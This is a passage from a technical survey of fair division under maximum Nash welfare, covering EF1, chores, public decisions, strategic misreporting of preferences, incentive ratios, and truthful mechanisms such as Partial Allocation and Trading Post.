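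The rule therefore cannot count it as an improvement when A's utility rises by a tiny percentage and B's falls by the same percentage. Many such steps can double A's utility and halve B's. The same argument applies to the steps in reverse, so the start and the end must rank equally, and the rule ranks outcomes by the product of the utilities.

These theorems do not rule out other rules in more limited settings. Spliddit accepts only whole numbers of points, and for whole-number values, replacing the logarithm of u with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u still guarantees EF1. The 2024 paper by Celine and colleagues gives an example in which this harmonic rule seems preferable. In a version with 100 people and 100 goods, the first person values only the first good, at 100. Every other person values the good with her own number at 1 and the one before it at 99.

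MNW avoids leaving anyone with nothing, so it gives each person the good with her own number. The first person gets 100 and the other 99 get 1 each. The harmonic rule leaves the second person with nothing, which raises 98 others from 1 to at least 99. Each person's values add up to 100, so the difference between their gains and her loss does not come from the units. The harmonic rule's allocation is also EF1 and Pareto optimal.

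Eckart and colleagues' normalized power means, which first divide each person's utility by her value for all the goods together, also guarantee EF1 for two people when p is zero or negative. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because these rules use people's values for goods they did not receive. With three or more people and a negative p, they can fail even a condition weaker than EF1.

### Finding the allocation

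Computing an MNW allocation of indivisible goods is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem is hard even for two people with identical values. The sum of their utilities is the same in every allocation, so the product is largest when the two bundles are as close to equal in value as possible. Finding that allocation would show whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that computing MNW remains NP-hard even if goods can have only three values. If each good is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, fast algorithms exist, and some versions of the rule also remove the incentive to lie.

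Fast algorithms can find allocations for which the n-th root of the product of utilities is within a constant factor of the maximum, but even a very close approximation may not be fair. Suppose two people are dividing 100 goods, each worth 1 to both of them. A split of 51 to 49 has a product of 2,499, against a maximum of 2,500. It violates EF1 because the person with 49 goods would envy the other even if we removed one of the 51.

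On Spliddit, people divide 1,000 points among the goods, so every utility is a whole number up to 1,000. Caragiannis and colleagues used this to replace the logarithm with straight line segments that match it at every whole number. Their program solved each of the Spliddit problems in less than three seconds, and random ones with 50 people and 150 goods in less than thirty. One user had to share about 1,400 inherited goods with nine siblings, and a problem of that size takes about fifteen seconds.

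They also worked out how precise the computation must be. If an allocation of this kind violates EF1, moving one good raises the product of two people's utilities. That product is a whole number no greater than a million, so it rises by at least one part in a million. An algorithm that detects every improvement of this size is therefore precise enough for EF1. It is also precise enough for Pareto optimality, though finding the exact MNW allocation may take more precision.

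### Burdens

Doing no chores is a natural zero, just as receiving no goods is, but it is each person's best outcome instead of the worst. Suppose A and B must share the washing and the cooking. Washing is a burden of 1 for A and 2 for B, and cooking is a burden of 2 for A and 1 for B. They can split either chore.

| Division | A's burden | B's burden | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A washes, B cooks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
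| A washes and does a quarter of the cooking | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| B cooks and does a quarter of the washing | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| A cooks, B washes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A does everything | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Minimizing the product of burdens makes one person do everything, and maximizing it gives both people the chore they mind more.

A competitive market can still divide chores, but it may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose each chore pays a wage, and everyone must earn \$1 in the least unpleasant way. The first three rows are all equilibria, and all are envy-free. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that the competitive divisions of chores are the critical points of the product among efficient divisions. Here the first row is a local minimum and the next two are local maxima. The number of competitive outcomes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and any method of choosing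 one must sometimes change its outcome abruptly when people's reports change only slightly. If people divide goods and chores together, and some division leaves everyone better off than receiving nothing, maximizing the product works as it does for goods.

Eckart and colleagues proved that no rule based only on people's total burdens can guarantee even approximate envy-freeness for chores. They get better results by first dividing each person's burdens by her burden from doing all the chores. With two people and indivisible chores, minimizing a power mean of these fractions with p of at least 2 guarantees both Pareto optimality and EF1, which for chores means that removing some chore from an envious person's own bundle eliminates her envy. With three or more people, no single value of p guarantees EF1 for every number of people.

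### Public decisions

When a group makes a decision that affects everybody, the concept of envy no longer applies. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are having dinner together. Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian food. If they go to an Italian restaurant, Bob gains nothing by changing seats with Alice. But if they also choose a film, he can accept her choice of restaurant in return for the film he wants.

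Conitzer and colleagues ask whether each of n people gets at least 1/n of what she would get by making every decision herself. No rule can guarantee this. Maximum Nash welfare guarantees that each person could reach that level by changing at most one decision in her favour, and its outcome is Pareto optimal.

Its other guarantees become much weaker. Suppose ten people make ten yes-or-no decisions. Nine of them get 1 from each yes and 0 from each no. The tenth, Dana, gets 1 from each no and 0.06 from each yes. If she controlled one decision, she would get at least 1, but MNW picks yes every time and leaves her with 0.6. Changing one decision to no would multiply her utility by 2.57 and each of the other nine people's utilities by 0.9. The product of everyone's utilities would then fall slightly, because 2.57 × 0.9⁹ is just under 1. With private goods, giving Dana one more good would take it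 from only one other person.

The general results show the same difference. One of Conitzer and colleagues' standards is the value a person would get from controlling an equal share of the decisions, rounded down, if those decisions were the ones that mattered least to her. MNW always guarantees each person at least this value for private goods, but only 1/n of it for public decisions.

Another standard is what a person would get if people took turns making decisions, she went last, and the others' choices were worth nothing to her. MNW guarantees more than half of this for private goods and again only 1/n for public decisions. Leximin, which helps the worst-off person first, meets both standards in full. But it may leave someone with less than 1/n of what she would get by making every decision herself, even if one decision were changed in her favour.

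## Lies about relative preferences that scale invariance does not stop

The guarantees of maximum Nash welfare hold for the values people report. A person can change the division in her favour by misreporting how much she wants one good compared with another, even if everyone's values must add up to the same total.

Suppose A and B are dividing some land and some water. A values all the land at 0.6 and all the water at 0.4, and B values them at 0.3 and 0.7. If both report honestly, A gets the land and B gets the water. Moving 1 percent of the water to A would raise A's utility by 0.67 percent and lower B's by 1 percent. Moving 1 percent of the land to B would lower A's utility by 1 percent and raise B's by 0.43 percent. Either change would reduce the product of their utilities.

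Now suppose A reports r for the land and 1 − r for the water. As long as r is above 0.3, her reports favour land more strongly than B's do, and she still gets all of it. If she also gets a share y of the water, the product of the reported utilities is

$$
\big[r + (1-r)\,y\big] \times 0.7\,(1-y)
$$

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives

$$
y = \frac{1-2r}{2(1-r)}
$$

If r is 1/2 or more, this is zero or negative, and A gets no water. As r falls from 1/2 towards 0.3, y rises towards 0.4/1.4 = 2/7. A's true utility rises towards 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71, and B's falls towards 0.5.

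A's honest and false reports both add up to 1, so giving everyone's reports the same total doesn't stop her. The play-money market that leads to the same division shows how she gains. Each person has \$1, and with honest reports the land and the water cost \$1 each. When A reports almost the same values as B, the land costs about 60 cents and the water about \$1.40, so she can buy the land and spend her other 40 cents on two sevenths of the water.

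A can't do better than this against an honest B. The rule always gives B at least half the value he reports for everything, which is 0.5 here, and A can't get more than 5/7 without pushing B below that.

### Losing bids and winning bids

No reasonable rule for dividing goods is both efficient and strategyproof, even when utilities are additive. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore ask how easily people can find a profitable lie. In their terms, a person's bid for a good is the value she reports for it. The bid loses if she gets none of the good and wins if she gets all of it.

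Under the egalitarian rule, which rescales and equalizes utilities, a person always gains by inflating her losing bids and deflating her winning ones, provided the lie is too small to change who receives a share of each good. This is the familiar bargaining tactic of playing down what you get and exaggerating what you give up.

The table shows A's true utility when she uses this tactic on the land and the water and B is honest.

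| A's report for land and water | Nash product | Egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 (honest) | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.286 | 0.284 |

Under the egalitarian rule, A gains from even the smallest lie. Under the product, she gains nothing until her report for land falls below 0.5, because until then water gives her less reported value per dollar than land. In the last row, her lie is too large. It makes B appear to care more about land than she does, so she gets about 71 percent of the water and no land.

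When there are only two goods, scale invariance makes the two halves of the tactic equivalent. Reports of 0.6 and 0.6 are equivalent to 0.5 and 0.5, so A could also keep her bid for the land unchanged and raise her bid for the water. She would have to raise it above 0.6 to change the outcome.

Ignoring small changes to losing bids is useful because, as Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out, a lie about how much someone values a good is presumably harder to detect afterwards if she never received it. They prove that the competitive rule, which maximizes the product of utilities, is the only efficient rule that treats identical people alike, always settles on a single set of utilities, and ignores changes to a losing bid as long as it stays a losing bid.

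People can still gain under the Nash product by misreporting their values for goods they do receive, but they need to know more to do it. Suppose A wants only land, C wants only water, and B values the land at α and the water at 1. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, if B receives some of both goods, his best report for the land is √α. When α is 1.44, he should understate it as 1.2. But if a fourth person also wants only land, his best report becomes √(2α), or about 1.70, so he should overstate it. Whether B should understate or overstate his value therefore depends on who else is taking part.

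### Reports with only two values

An arbitrator could try to prevent these lies by limiting what people can report. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* shows that maximizing the product is still not strategyproof when each person has only two values, one for the goods she likes best and one for all the others. In its example, a person values one good at 10 and four others at 1 each. If she is honest, she gets all of her favourite and nothing else. She can gain by lying without changing which good she reports as her favourite. If she reports 8 instead of 1 for the others, she keeps her favourite and also receives a total of three eighths of a unit of two other goods, so her true utility rises from 10 to 10.375.

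If the two values are 1 and 0 for everybody, people can misreport only whether they like something, not how strongly. Maximizing the product of utilities then resists lies, even coordinated ones, as long as receiving nothing is worth zero and the goods are divisible. The Nash bargaining rule for random assignment lacks this protection because its baseline is an equal chance of every item, and a person can raise her own baseline by claiming to like more items, as in the earlier example.

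In the paper's proof, A and B like only the first of five items, C and D like only the second, and a fifth person likes the rest. If everyone reports honestly, A, B, C and D each get the item they like with probability 0.5.

If B claims to like the second item too, his baseline is 0.4, and A, C and D each have a baseline of 0.2. The first two items can give these four people a total utility of 2, and their baselines add up to 1, so their gains add up to at most 1. For a fixed total, the product of the gains is largest when they are equal, at 0.25 each. A, C and D then get 0.45 each, and B gets 0.65.

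A takes 0.45 of the first item, so B gets the remaining 0.55. The other 0.10 of B's reported utility comes from the second item, which is worthless to him. His true utility still rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and A now envies him.

With zero baselines, B would gain nothing from the same lie. The four people would share two items equally, at 0.5 each, and B would get half of the first item, as before.

### Lies about attitudes to risk

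With a single good, nobody can lie about which good she prefers, but she can still lie about how her utility rises with her share. Suppose A gets a share x and reports a utility of xᵃ, and B gets the rest and reports (1 − x)ᵇ. The logarithm of the product is

$$
a \log x + b \log (1-x)
$$

and it peaks at x = a/(a + b). Multiplying A's utility by ten would only add a constant to this expression. Raising it to a power multiplies its logarithm instead, so the exponent gives A the extra weight that a change of unit cannot. If B reports 1 − x, then reporting x² instead of x raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

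Someone whose utility is x² would prefer a coin toss between all of a good and none of it to half of it for certain. Many bargaining models exclude such reports by allowing only concave utilities, for which each extra bit of a good adds no more utility than the last. The more concave a person's utility is, the more she avoids risk.

Under this restriction the largest exponent A can report is 1. Her share a/(a + b) rises with a, so reporting 1 is best for her whatever B reports, which makes it a dominant strategy. Crawford and Varian (1979) established this result for one good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Both people report a utility that rises in a straight line with their share, and each gets half, however cautious they really are.

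Kannai's *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (1977) gives the corresponding result for several goods. It assumes that everybody knows how each person ranks bundles received for certain, so people can lie only about their attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs's *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) explains that each person's dominant strategy is then to report the least concave utility that fits her known ranking, which means claiming to be as tolerant of risk as the rule allows.

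The equal split depends on the ban on risk-loving reports. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, accepts the ban when an arbitrator can enforce it, but sees no reason why people willing to lie would obey it when they negotiate without one. He lets two people report any increasing utility function. If their reports are so risk-loving that the set of possible utilities is no longer convex, a coin toss gives everything to one of them.

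His example has two goods but works the same way with one. Suppose A's true utility is √x and B's is 1 − x, where x is A's share of the good. If both report honestly, A gets 1/3. If only concave reports are allowed, A claims to be risk-neutral, like B, and gets 1/2. If any increasing report is allowed, there are no dominant strategies, and any share for A from 1/4 to 1/2 can be an equilibrium outcome. Outside this range, one of them would prefer a coin toss for the whole good.

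To get the best of these outcomes for himself, B reports that a share y is worth 1 − √(1 − y) to him, which makes three quarters of the good worth only half as much as all of it. The Nash rule gives each person at least half the utility they report for the whole good, so A can't get more than a quarter unless she forces the coin toss, which is worth no more to her. B secures 3/4 if he can commit to this report before A chooses hers, but A secures 1/2 if she commits first. The ban on risk-loving reports therefore gives A the best outcome in her range, and Gómez concludes that it favours whoever is more cautious.

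These results also assume that agreements carry no risk. In van Damme and Lang's example of a lottery for a dollar, appearing more cautious helped A because disagreement left each person 25 cents for certain. If disagreement left both with nothing, her attitude to risk would make no difference, because each person could only end up with a dollar or nothing.

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, explain why claiming to tolerate as much risk as possible is not a dominant strategy in every bargaining problem. When a deal may leave someone worse off than no deal, a more cautious person needs better terms before she will accept it. For cases in which disagreement has a certain result, they work out when risk aversion helps, hurts or makes no difference.

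### When everyone lies

In the example with one good, lying about risk arguably made the outcome fairer, because it raised the more cautious person's share from the third she got under honest reports to half. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found something similar for two people who divide several goods and can also lie about which goods they prefer.

Players may report any concave, increasing utility and also propose how to break ties. Sobel proved that every constrained equal-income competitive allocation for their true utilities is an equilibrium outcome. Such an allocation comes from the play-money market when nobody can ask for more of a good than there is.

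For example, if A and B both report 0.5 for the land and 0.5 for the water, every division that gives each of them half of the reported value ties for the largest product. Suppose both propose that A get the land and B the water. If A changes her report, B is still guaranteed half of the value he reports, which here means at least one unit of goods in total. A can then get at most one unit, and she already has the unit she likes best, the land, so she can't gain. B can't gain either, for the same reason.

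Other pairs of identical reports are also equilibria. In each row below, both people make the same report and propose the same way of breaking the tie.

| Both report for land and water | A receives | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | Land and 2/7 of the water | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Land | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5/6 of the land | 0.50 | 0.75 |

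All three outcomes are efficient and envy-free for the true utilities. Honest reports would have led to the middle row, and with additive utilities, lying can at best restore the division that honest reports give. In the other rows, one person gets all the gains from trade over an equal split.

The result also holds for rules other than the Nash product. Sobel's theorem covers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution too, and *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) proves the same result for any number of people under the rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up.

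Equilibria need not all be this fair. Kıbrıs extends Sobel's result to any number of people who bring their own goods to the negotiation, but his proof that equilibrium outcomes must be competitive covers only equilibria in which everyone reports a fixed value per unit of each good. With three or more people, the proof also requires that everyone prefer having some of every good to having none of one. He suggests that a planner could restrict people to fixed-value reports. He warns that, in general, the outcome after manipulation may not even be efficient.

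Public goods are more difficult because lies can leave a worthwhile one unproduced, as Kıbrıs shows. Suppose a unit of street lighting costs \$1 and is worth 70 cents to each of two neighbours. They should buy it, but if both claim it is worth only 20 cents, no lighting gets built, and neither can gain by changing only their own report. Under the rule, a neighbour never pays more than the 20 cents he says a unit is worth, so the other would have to pay at least 80 cents for something worth 70 to her. Kıbrıs also shows that this can't happen when reports give a fixed value per unit and people always prefer having some money and some of the public good to having none of one.

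Even where the fair equilibria exist, people have to find them. With one good and only concave reports allowed, A can choose her best lie without knowing anything about B, but the result is an equal split, which an arbitrator could have imposed without asking for reports. With several goods and unknown preferences, her best report depends on B's. She has to predict what he will report and how he will propose to break ties, though she doesn't need to know his true utility. The arbitrator can't tell her which prices are right without already knowing both people's preferences.

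If A and B each try for the equilibrium that is best for themselves, A reports 0.3 for the land and 0.7 for the water, while B reports 0.6 for the land and 0.4 for the water. A then appears to want the water and B the land, so each gets the good they value less. A's true utility is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, although splitting both goods equally would have given each 0.5.

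## How much a lie can gain, and mechanisms that remove the gain

When A and B divided the land and the water, A's best lie raised her utility from 0.6 to about 0.71, a factor of 1.19. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which anyone can raise their utility by lying, in any problem, so a strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. Multiplying all of A's utilities by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to them changes it.

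*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies groups that divide a budget among public projects. Each voter lists the projects she approves, and her utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to them. The paper starts from a 2021 proof by Florian Brandl and colleagues that no strategyproof rule is efficient and also gives every voter a positive share, meaning that some of the budget goes to a project she approves.

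Simple rules can meet two of the three requirements. Giving the whole budget to the project with the most approvals is efficient, and it is strategyproof because nobody can make an approval count for more than one. But voters who dislike that project get nothing. Splitting the budget equally among all the projects gives everyone something and leaves no reason to lie, but it wastes money on projects that few people want. The Nash rule is efficient and gives everyone a positive share, so it must sometimes let a voter gain by lying.

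In an example from Aziz and colleagues, seven voters choose among a park, a bus line and a clinic. Two approve only the park, three approve the park and the bus line, one approves only the clinic, and the last voter, Eve, approves the bus line and the clinic. If everyone is honest, the Nash rule spends 2/3 of the budget on the park, 1/12 on the bus line and 1/4 on the clinic, so Eve's utility is 1/3. If she claims to approve only the bus line, the bus line gets 2/7 and the clinic still gets 1/7, because the other clinic supporter would otherwise have nothing. Her true utility rises to 3/7, a gain of 29 percent. This is free riding, since Eve stops supporting a project that someone else will support anyway.

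### Why nobody can more than double her utility

Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash rule has an incentive ratio of 2. The result holds even if voters can report any concave, non-negative utility function over budgets that isn't zero everywhere.

Suppose there are n voters, and A is thinking of lying. Let p be the budget the rule picks if she is honest, q the one it picks if she lies, and z the one it picks if she doesn't vote. The other voters' reports are the same in all three cases.

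Since p maximizes the product for the honest reports, no other budget can make the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. Therefore

$$
\sum_{j} \frac{u_j(q)}{u_j(p)} \le n
$$

If A's term in this sum were more than 2, the others' terms would have to add up to less than n − 2. The rest of the proof shows that they can't.

The next step limits how much A can cost the others. Since q maximizes the product for the reports that include her lie, the same inequality holds when we compare z with q. A's reported utility at z is not negative, so we can drop her term:

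$$
\sum_{j \ne A} \frac{u_j(z)}{u_j(q)} \le n
$$

These n − 1 ratios average at most n/(n − 1). For a given average, the product of several numbers is largest when they are all equal, so

$$
\prod_{j \ne A} \frac{u_j(z)}{u_j(q)} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)^{n-1} < e
$$

The product of the other voters' utilities at q is therefore more than 1/e of the product at z. The product at p is no higher than at z, because the budget z maximizes it. So the product of the ratios u_j(q)/u_j(p) for the other voters is more than 1/e.

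The last step turns this product into a sum. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The logarithms of these ratios add up to more than −1, which gives

$$
\sum_{j \ne A} \frac{u_j(q)}{u_j(p)} > (n-1)\,e^{-1/(n-1)} > n-2
$$

The first inequality then leaves less than 2 for A.

If we use the exact factor instead of e, the limit is 2 − 1/n, which is 1.5 for two people and 1.9 for ten. By the same calculation, A's lie can lower the geometric mean of the others' utilities by at most a fraction 1/n.

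The proof only requires that outcomes can be mixed, so it also covers the division of goods, where the limit of 2 − 1/n is exact. Suppose ten people are dividing some land that only A wants and some water that everybody wants, and A values all the water nine times as much as the land. If she is honest, she gets the land and the other nine share the water. If she claims to care almost only about water, she still gets the land, because nobody else wants it, and she also gets nearly a tenth of the water. Her utility rises from 1 to almost 1.9.

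Groups face a similar limit. If s voters lie together, the factor 1/e becomes e⁻ˢ, and the members' own ratios add up to at most 2s. So they can't all more than double their utilities, but the theorem doesn't rule out one member doing so while another gains less.

### Whether another rule could do better

In budget division, too, a voter can nearly double her utility under the Nash rule by lying. Aziz and colleagues construct a family of examples, one of which has 211 voters choosing among a library and ten playgrounds. Of these voters, 101 want only the library, 100 like all the playgrounds equally, and each of the other ten likes the library and one particular playground.

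With honest ballots, the library gets 52 percent of the budget and each playground gets 4.8 percent, so each of the last ten voters has a utility of 0.57. Suppose one of them claims to want only her playground. The 100 playground supporters don't mind which playground gets built, so the rule moves all the playground money to hers. The library still gets 52 percent, so the whole budget now goes to projects she likes and her utility is 1. With more playgrounds and enough additional voters, the factor by which the lie multiplies her utility approaches 2.

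The same examples work against every rule that guarantees average fair share. This condition requires that any group of voters who all approve the same project have an average utility at least equal to the group's fraction of the electorate. The Nash rule is the only commonly studied rule that meets it.

Aziz and colleagues prove that any rule that maximizes a sum h(u₁) + … + h(uₙ), where h is increasing and strictly concave, has a ratio of at least 2. This includes power means with exponents just below 1, even though the ordinary sum is strategyproof here. The proof uses examples in which exactly half of the voters approve each project. Every budget then gives the same total utility, so even a slight preference for equality decides the outcome. In the example with 18 voters, equality requires giving half of the budget to each of two projects. One voter can raise her utility from 0.5 to at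 least 0.9 by no longer approving one of them.

The same lower bound holds for efficient rules that give every group its proportional share of spending, treat voters and projects alike, and don't change their choice when unfunded projects are removed. A rule that gives up efficiency can get below 2. With ten projects, for example, it could split ten elevenths of the budget equally among them and apply the Nash rule to the rest, for a ratio of at most 4/3, but then the votes would not affect how most of the money is spent.

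### Typical gains

Under the egalitarian rule, which helps the worst-off voter first, the ratio grows with the number of projects. With m projects, an equal split gives everyone at least 1/m, so a lie can multiply a voter's utility by at most m. Aziz and colleagues show that this factor can reach (m − 2)/2. In their example with 22 projects and 100 voters, a voter who likes 13 of the projects raises her utility from 0.1 to 1 by claiming to like only one.

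They also simulated elections with ten projects and between 10 and 100 voters. For each number of voters, they drew 1,000 sets of ballots from each of three statistical models. For every set, they tried every possible false ballot for every voter and recorded the largest gain. Besides the Nash and egalitarian rules, they tested two rules that give each voter control of an equal part of the budget and fund projects one after another, roughly in order of popularity. The first two columns of results are for 100 voters and show the range across the three models.

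| Rule | Elections where some lie pays | Average largest gain | Highest factor at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 11–18% | 1.64 |
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 73–74% | 3.61 |
| Fair utilitarian | 70–92% | 10–17% | 7 |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 29–152% | 37 |

In almost every simulated election under the Nash rule, at least one voter could gain by lying, but the gain was small. The figures are for the voter who could gain the most in each election and who knows every other ballot, so a typical voter would gain less. Average gains were about as small under the fair utilitarian rule, even though its incentive ratio grows with the number of voters. A worst-case ratio is therefore a poor guide to typical gains. The simulated ballots may not resemble real ones.

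Aziz and colleagues suggest that a small gain may not be worth the effort of learning the other voters' preferences and working out the best lie. This is plausible for complicated lies, but some useful lies are simple. A voter who is sure that the library will be popular can leave it off her ballot without knowing much else.

### Lies that the bound does not cover

The proof drops A's own term because her reported utility can't be negative. This step fails if she claims a baseline above her worst outcome, which is why such a claim can still multiply her share by up to n. In the earlier group of ten, A falsely claimed a baseline of 0.9 and got 0.91, while each of the others got 0.01. Her reported gain is −0.9 when she is absent and 0.01 when she is present, a ratio of −90. Each of the others would get 0.111 without her, 11.1 times as much as with her, so their nine ratios add up to 100 instead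 of at most 10.

An arbitrator can't fix this by treating A's negative gains as zero. Her report would then be flat up to 0.9 and rise after that, so it wouldn't be concave. The risk-loving report xᵃ isn't concave either, and without lotteries a large enough exponent gets A almost the whole good.

The theorem also holds the number of voters fixed, so it doesn't limit what A can gain by entering under several names.

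### Land and markets

When land is divided, a person can also lie about where the good soil ends, which changes the plots that the rule works with. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proves that maximum Nash welfare still has an incentive ratio of 2, assuming each person's value per acre is constant within each of finitely many plots. The result holds even if the rule must give out all the land.

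This result holds only if people can receive scattered pieces. If each person must get one connected piece, the incentive ratio of every envy-free mechanism grows in proportion to the number of people. For two people who can receive scattered pieces, Bei and colleagues give an envy-free mechanism with a ratio of 4/3.

For play-money markets, *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) lists exact ratios from earlier work. The ratio is 2 when utilities are additive and also when people need goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. It is about 1.44 when each person always spends a fixed fraction of her budget on each good. For additive utilities, the limit of 2 holds even if budgets are unequal.

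There is no limit to how much a person can gain by lying if people bring goods to the market instead of receiving a budget. In the paper's example, the market has more than one equilibrium. It can reach one that is very bad for a person when she is honest and one that is very good for her when she lies, so part of the gain may come from which equilibrium the market reaches.

### Yes-or-no values

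For goods that cannot be split, truth-telling and efficiency conflict even more sharply. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues report in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that the only rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto optimal for additive utilities is serial dictatorship. Under this rule, the first person takes everything she wants, then the second person takes what she wants from the rest, and so on. The result holds even if goods can have only three different values.

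Maximum Nash welfare avoids the conflict when each good is worth either 1 or 0 to each person. Halpern and colleagues prove that in this case it is Pareto optimal, EF1 and group strategyproof, meaning that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. The result requires the rule to break ties in a fixed order of people and to throw away goods that nobody claims to like.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose A likes a lamp and a chair and B likes only the lamp. If both are honest, B gets the lamp and A gets the chair. If A denies liking the chair, both appear to want only the lamp, and A gets it if she comes first in the tie-breaking order. If the rule also gave her the unclaimed chair, she would have both goods. Throwing the chair away leaves her with one good she likes, so she gains nothing by lying.

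The drawback of this protection is that people can't say how much they like something. If A and B both like a painting and a chair, the rule may give A the chair and B the painting even if each would much rather have what the other got.

Yes-or-no reports don't give the same protection when people choose public projects. Eve could stop supporting the clinic and still benefit if her neighbour paid for it, whereas A gets no use from the lamp if it goes to B.

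### Throwing part of each share away

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, make honesty optimal for divisible goods without restricting people to two values. Their Partial Allocation mechanism first finds the division x that maximizes the product, then lets each person keep only a fraction of her bundle and discards the rest. Let z be the division the rule would pick without A. The fraction she keeps is

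$$
f_A = \prod_{j \ne A} \frac{u_j(x)}{u_j(z)}
$$

The more A's presence costs the others, the less she keeps. If a fraction of a bundle is worth the same fraction of its utility, she ends up with

$$
f_A\,u_A(x) = \frac{u_A(x)\,\prod_{j \ne A} u_j(x)}{\prod_{j \ne A} u_j(z)}
$$

Her report can't affect the denominator, and the numerator is the product of her true utility and the others' reported utilities. She therefore wants the rule to maximize this product, which it does if she reports honestly. This is true whatever the others report, so she doesn't need to predict their reports.

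With honest reports, A's land is worth 0.6 to her and B's water is worth 0.7 to him. Without A, B would have everything, which is worth 1 to him, so A keeps 70 percent of the land. Likewise, B keeps 60 percent of the water. Each gets a utility of 0.42. If A told her earlier lie, her bundle would be worth about 0.71 to her, but B's utility would be only 0.5, so she would keep half of her bundle and get 0.36.

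Everyone keeps at least 1/e of her bundle, or about 37 percent, by the same argument that gave the factor 1/e above. The worst case is a single good that everybody wants. If ten people share it, each keeps 39 percent of her tenth, and the mechanism destroys the other 61 percent of the good. Everyone keeps her whole bundle when ten people want ten different goods, because nobody's presence reduces what the others get.

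Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism for n people can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of her utility under the Nash rule. This bound is 3/4 for two people and approaches 1/2 for large groups. To see why, suppose A and B each have a different favourite good worth 201, and value each of the 201 other goods at 1. The Nash rule gives each their favourite and half of the remaining 200 goods, for a utility of 301. If A claimed to value every good equally, the rule would give her everything except B's favourite.

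A mechanism that guaranteed 80 percent would then have to give A about 80 percent of those goods. Her favourite looks like any other good in her false report, so she could get 80 percent of that too, for a true utility of about 320. To keep A and B honest, the mechanism would have to give each of them at least 320 when they told the truth, which is impossible because 301 each is already efficient.

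Cole and colleagues give a second truthful mechanism, for additive utilities, with a better guarantee when demand for every good is high. They had in mind the mass privatization in Czechoslovakia, where citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. If the price of every good in the play-money market is at least the combined budgets of nine people, everyone gets at least 90 percent of the utility she would get under the Nash rule.

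Bei and colleagues show that Partial Allocation is no longer truthful for land of varying quality. A person can hide differences within a plot and hope that the mechanism discards the part she likes least. Its incentive ratio is between 1.44 and 2.72, although the mechanism can be truthful on average if it chooses at random what to discard. They also show that, for ordinary divisible goods, the mechanism can discard less if some manipulation is allowed. One intermediate version guarantees 61 percent of the Nash utility and has an incentive ratio of at most 1.41.

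Discarding goods may be unacceptable or hard to commit to. If A and B expect to divide the leftover land later, the mechanism loses its penalty and therefore its protection against lying.

### Letting people spend a budget

In *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) accept that people will act strategically and ask how good the result can still be. In a mechanism called Trading Post, each person gets the same play-money budget and decides how much to spend on each good, instead of reporting utilities. Each good is then split in proportion to what people spent on it.

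"Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents" studies the Trading Post mechanism, in which each person divides a fixed budget among the goods and receives a share of each good in proportion to their bid. The paper proves that for any concave utilities, the geometric mean of people's true utilities is at least half of the maximum in every equilibrium. When people need goods in fixed proportions, a version with a small minimum bid can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. A mechanism that asks people to report their utilities and maximizes the product of the reports also achieves at least half in equilibrium when utilities are additive. But when people need goods in fixed proportions, the equilibria of this second mechanism can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of people.

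The difference comes from what a person must spend to make a false bid. When A raised her reported value for water, the price of land fell, even if she ended up with little water. Under Trading Post, a person can change the price of a good only by spending on it, and her choices don't alter how the others spend their money.

In the Trading Post equilibrium for the land and the water, A spends 59 percent of her budget on land and B spends 29 percent of his.

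| Method | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product, both honest | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Nash product, only A lies | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Equal split of both goods | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partial Allocation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Trading Post | 0.55 | 0.54 |

An equal split also gives no one a reason to lie, and in this example both people do better under it than under Partial Allocation. Partial Allocation has the advantage in larger groups with different tastes. If ten people each have a different favourite good, an equal split gives each person only a tenth of their favourite.

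Trading Post allocates everything and does better than the equal split here, but it is less efficient than the Nash division with honest reports. Its guarantee for each individual is weaker than its bound on the geometric mean. In equilibrium, it guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of her utility for all the goods together, whereas Partial Allocation guarantees her 1/e of what the Nash rule would give her.

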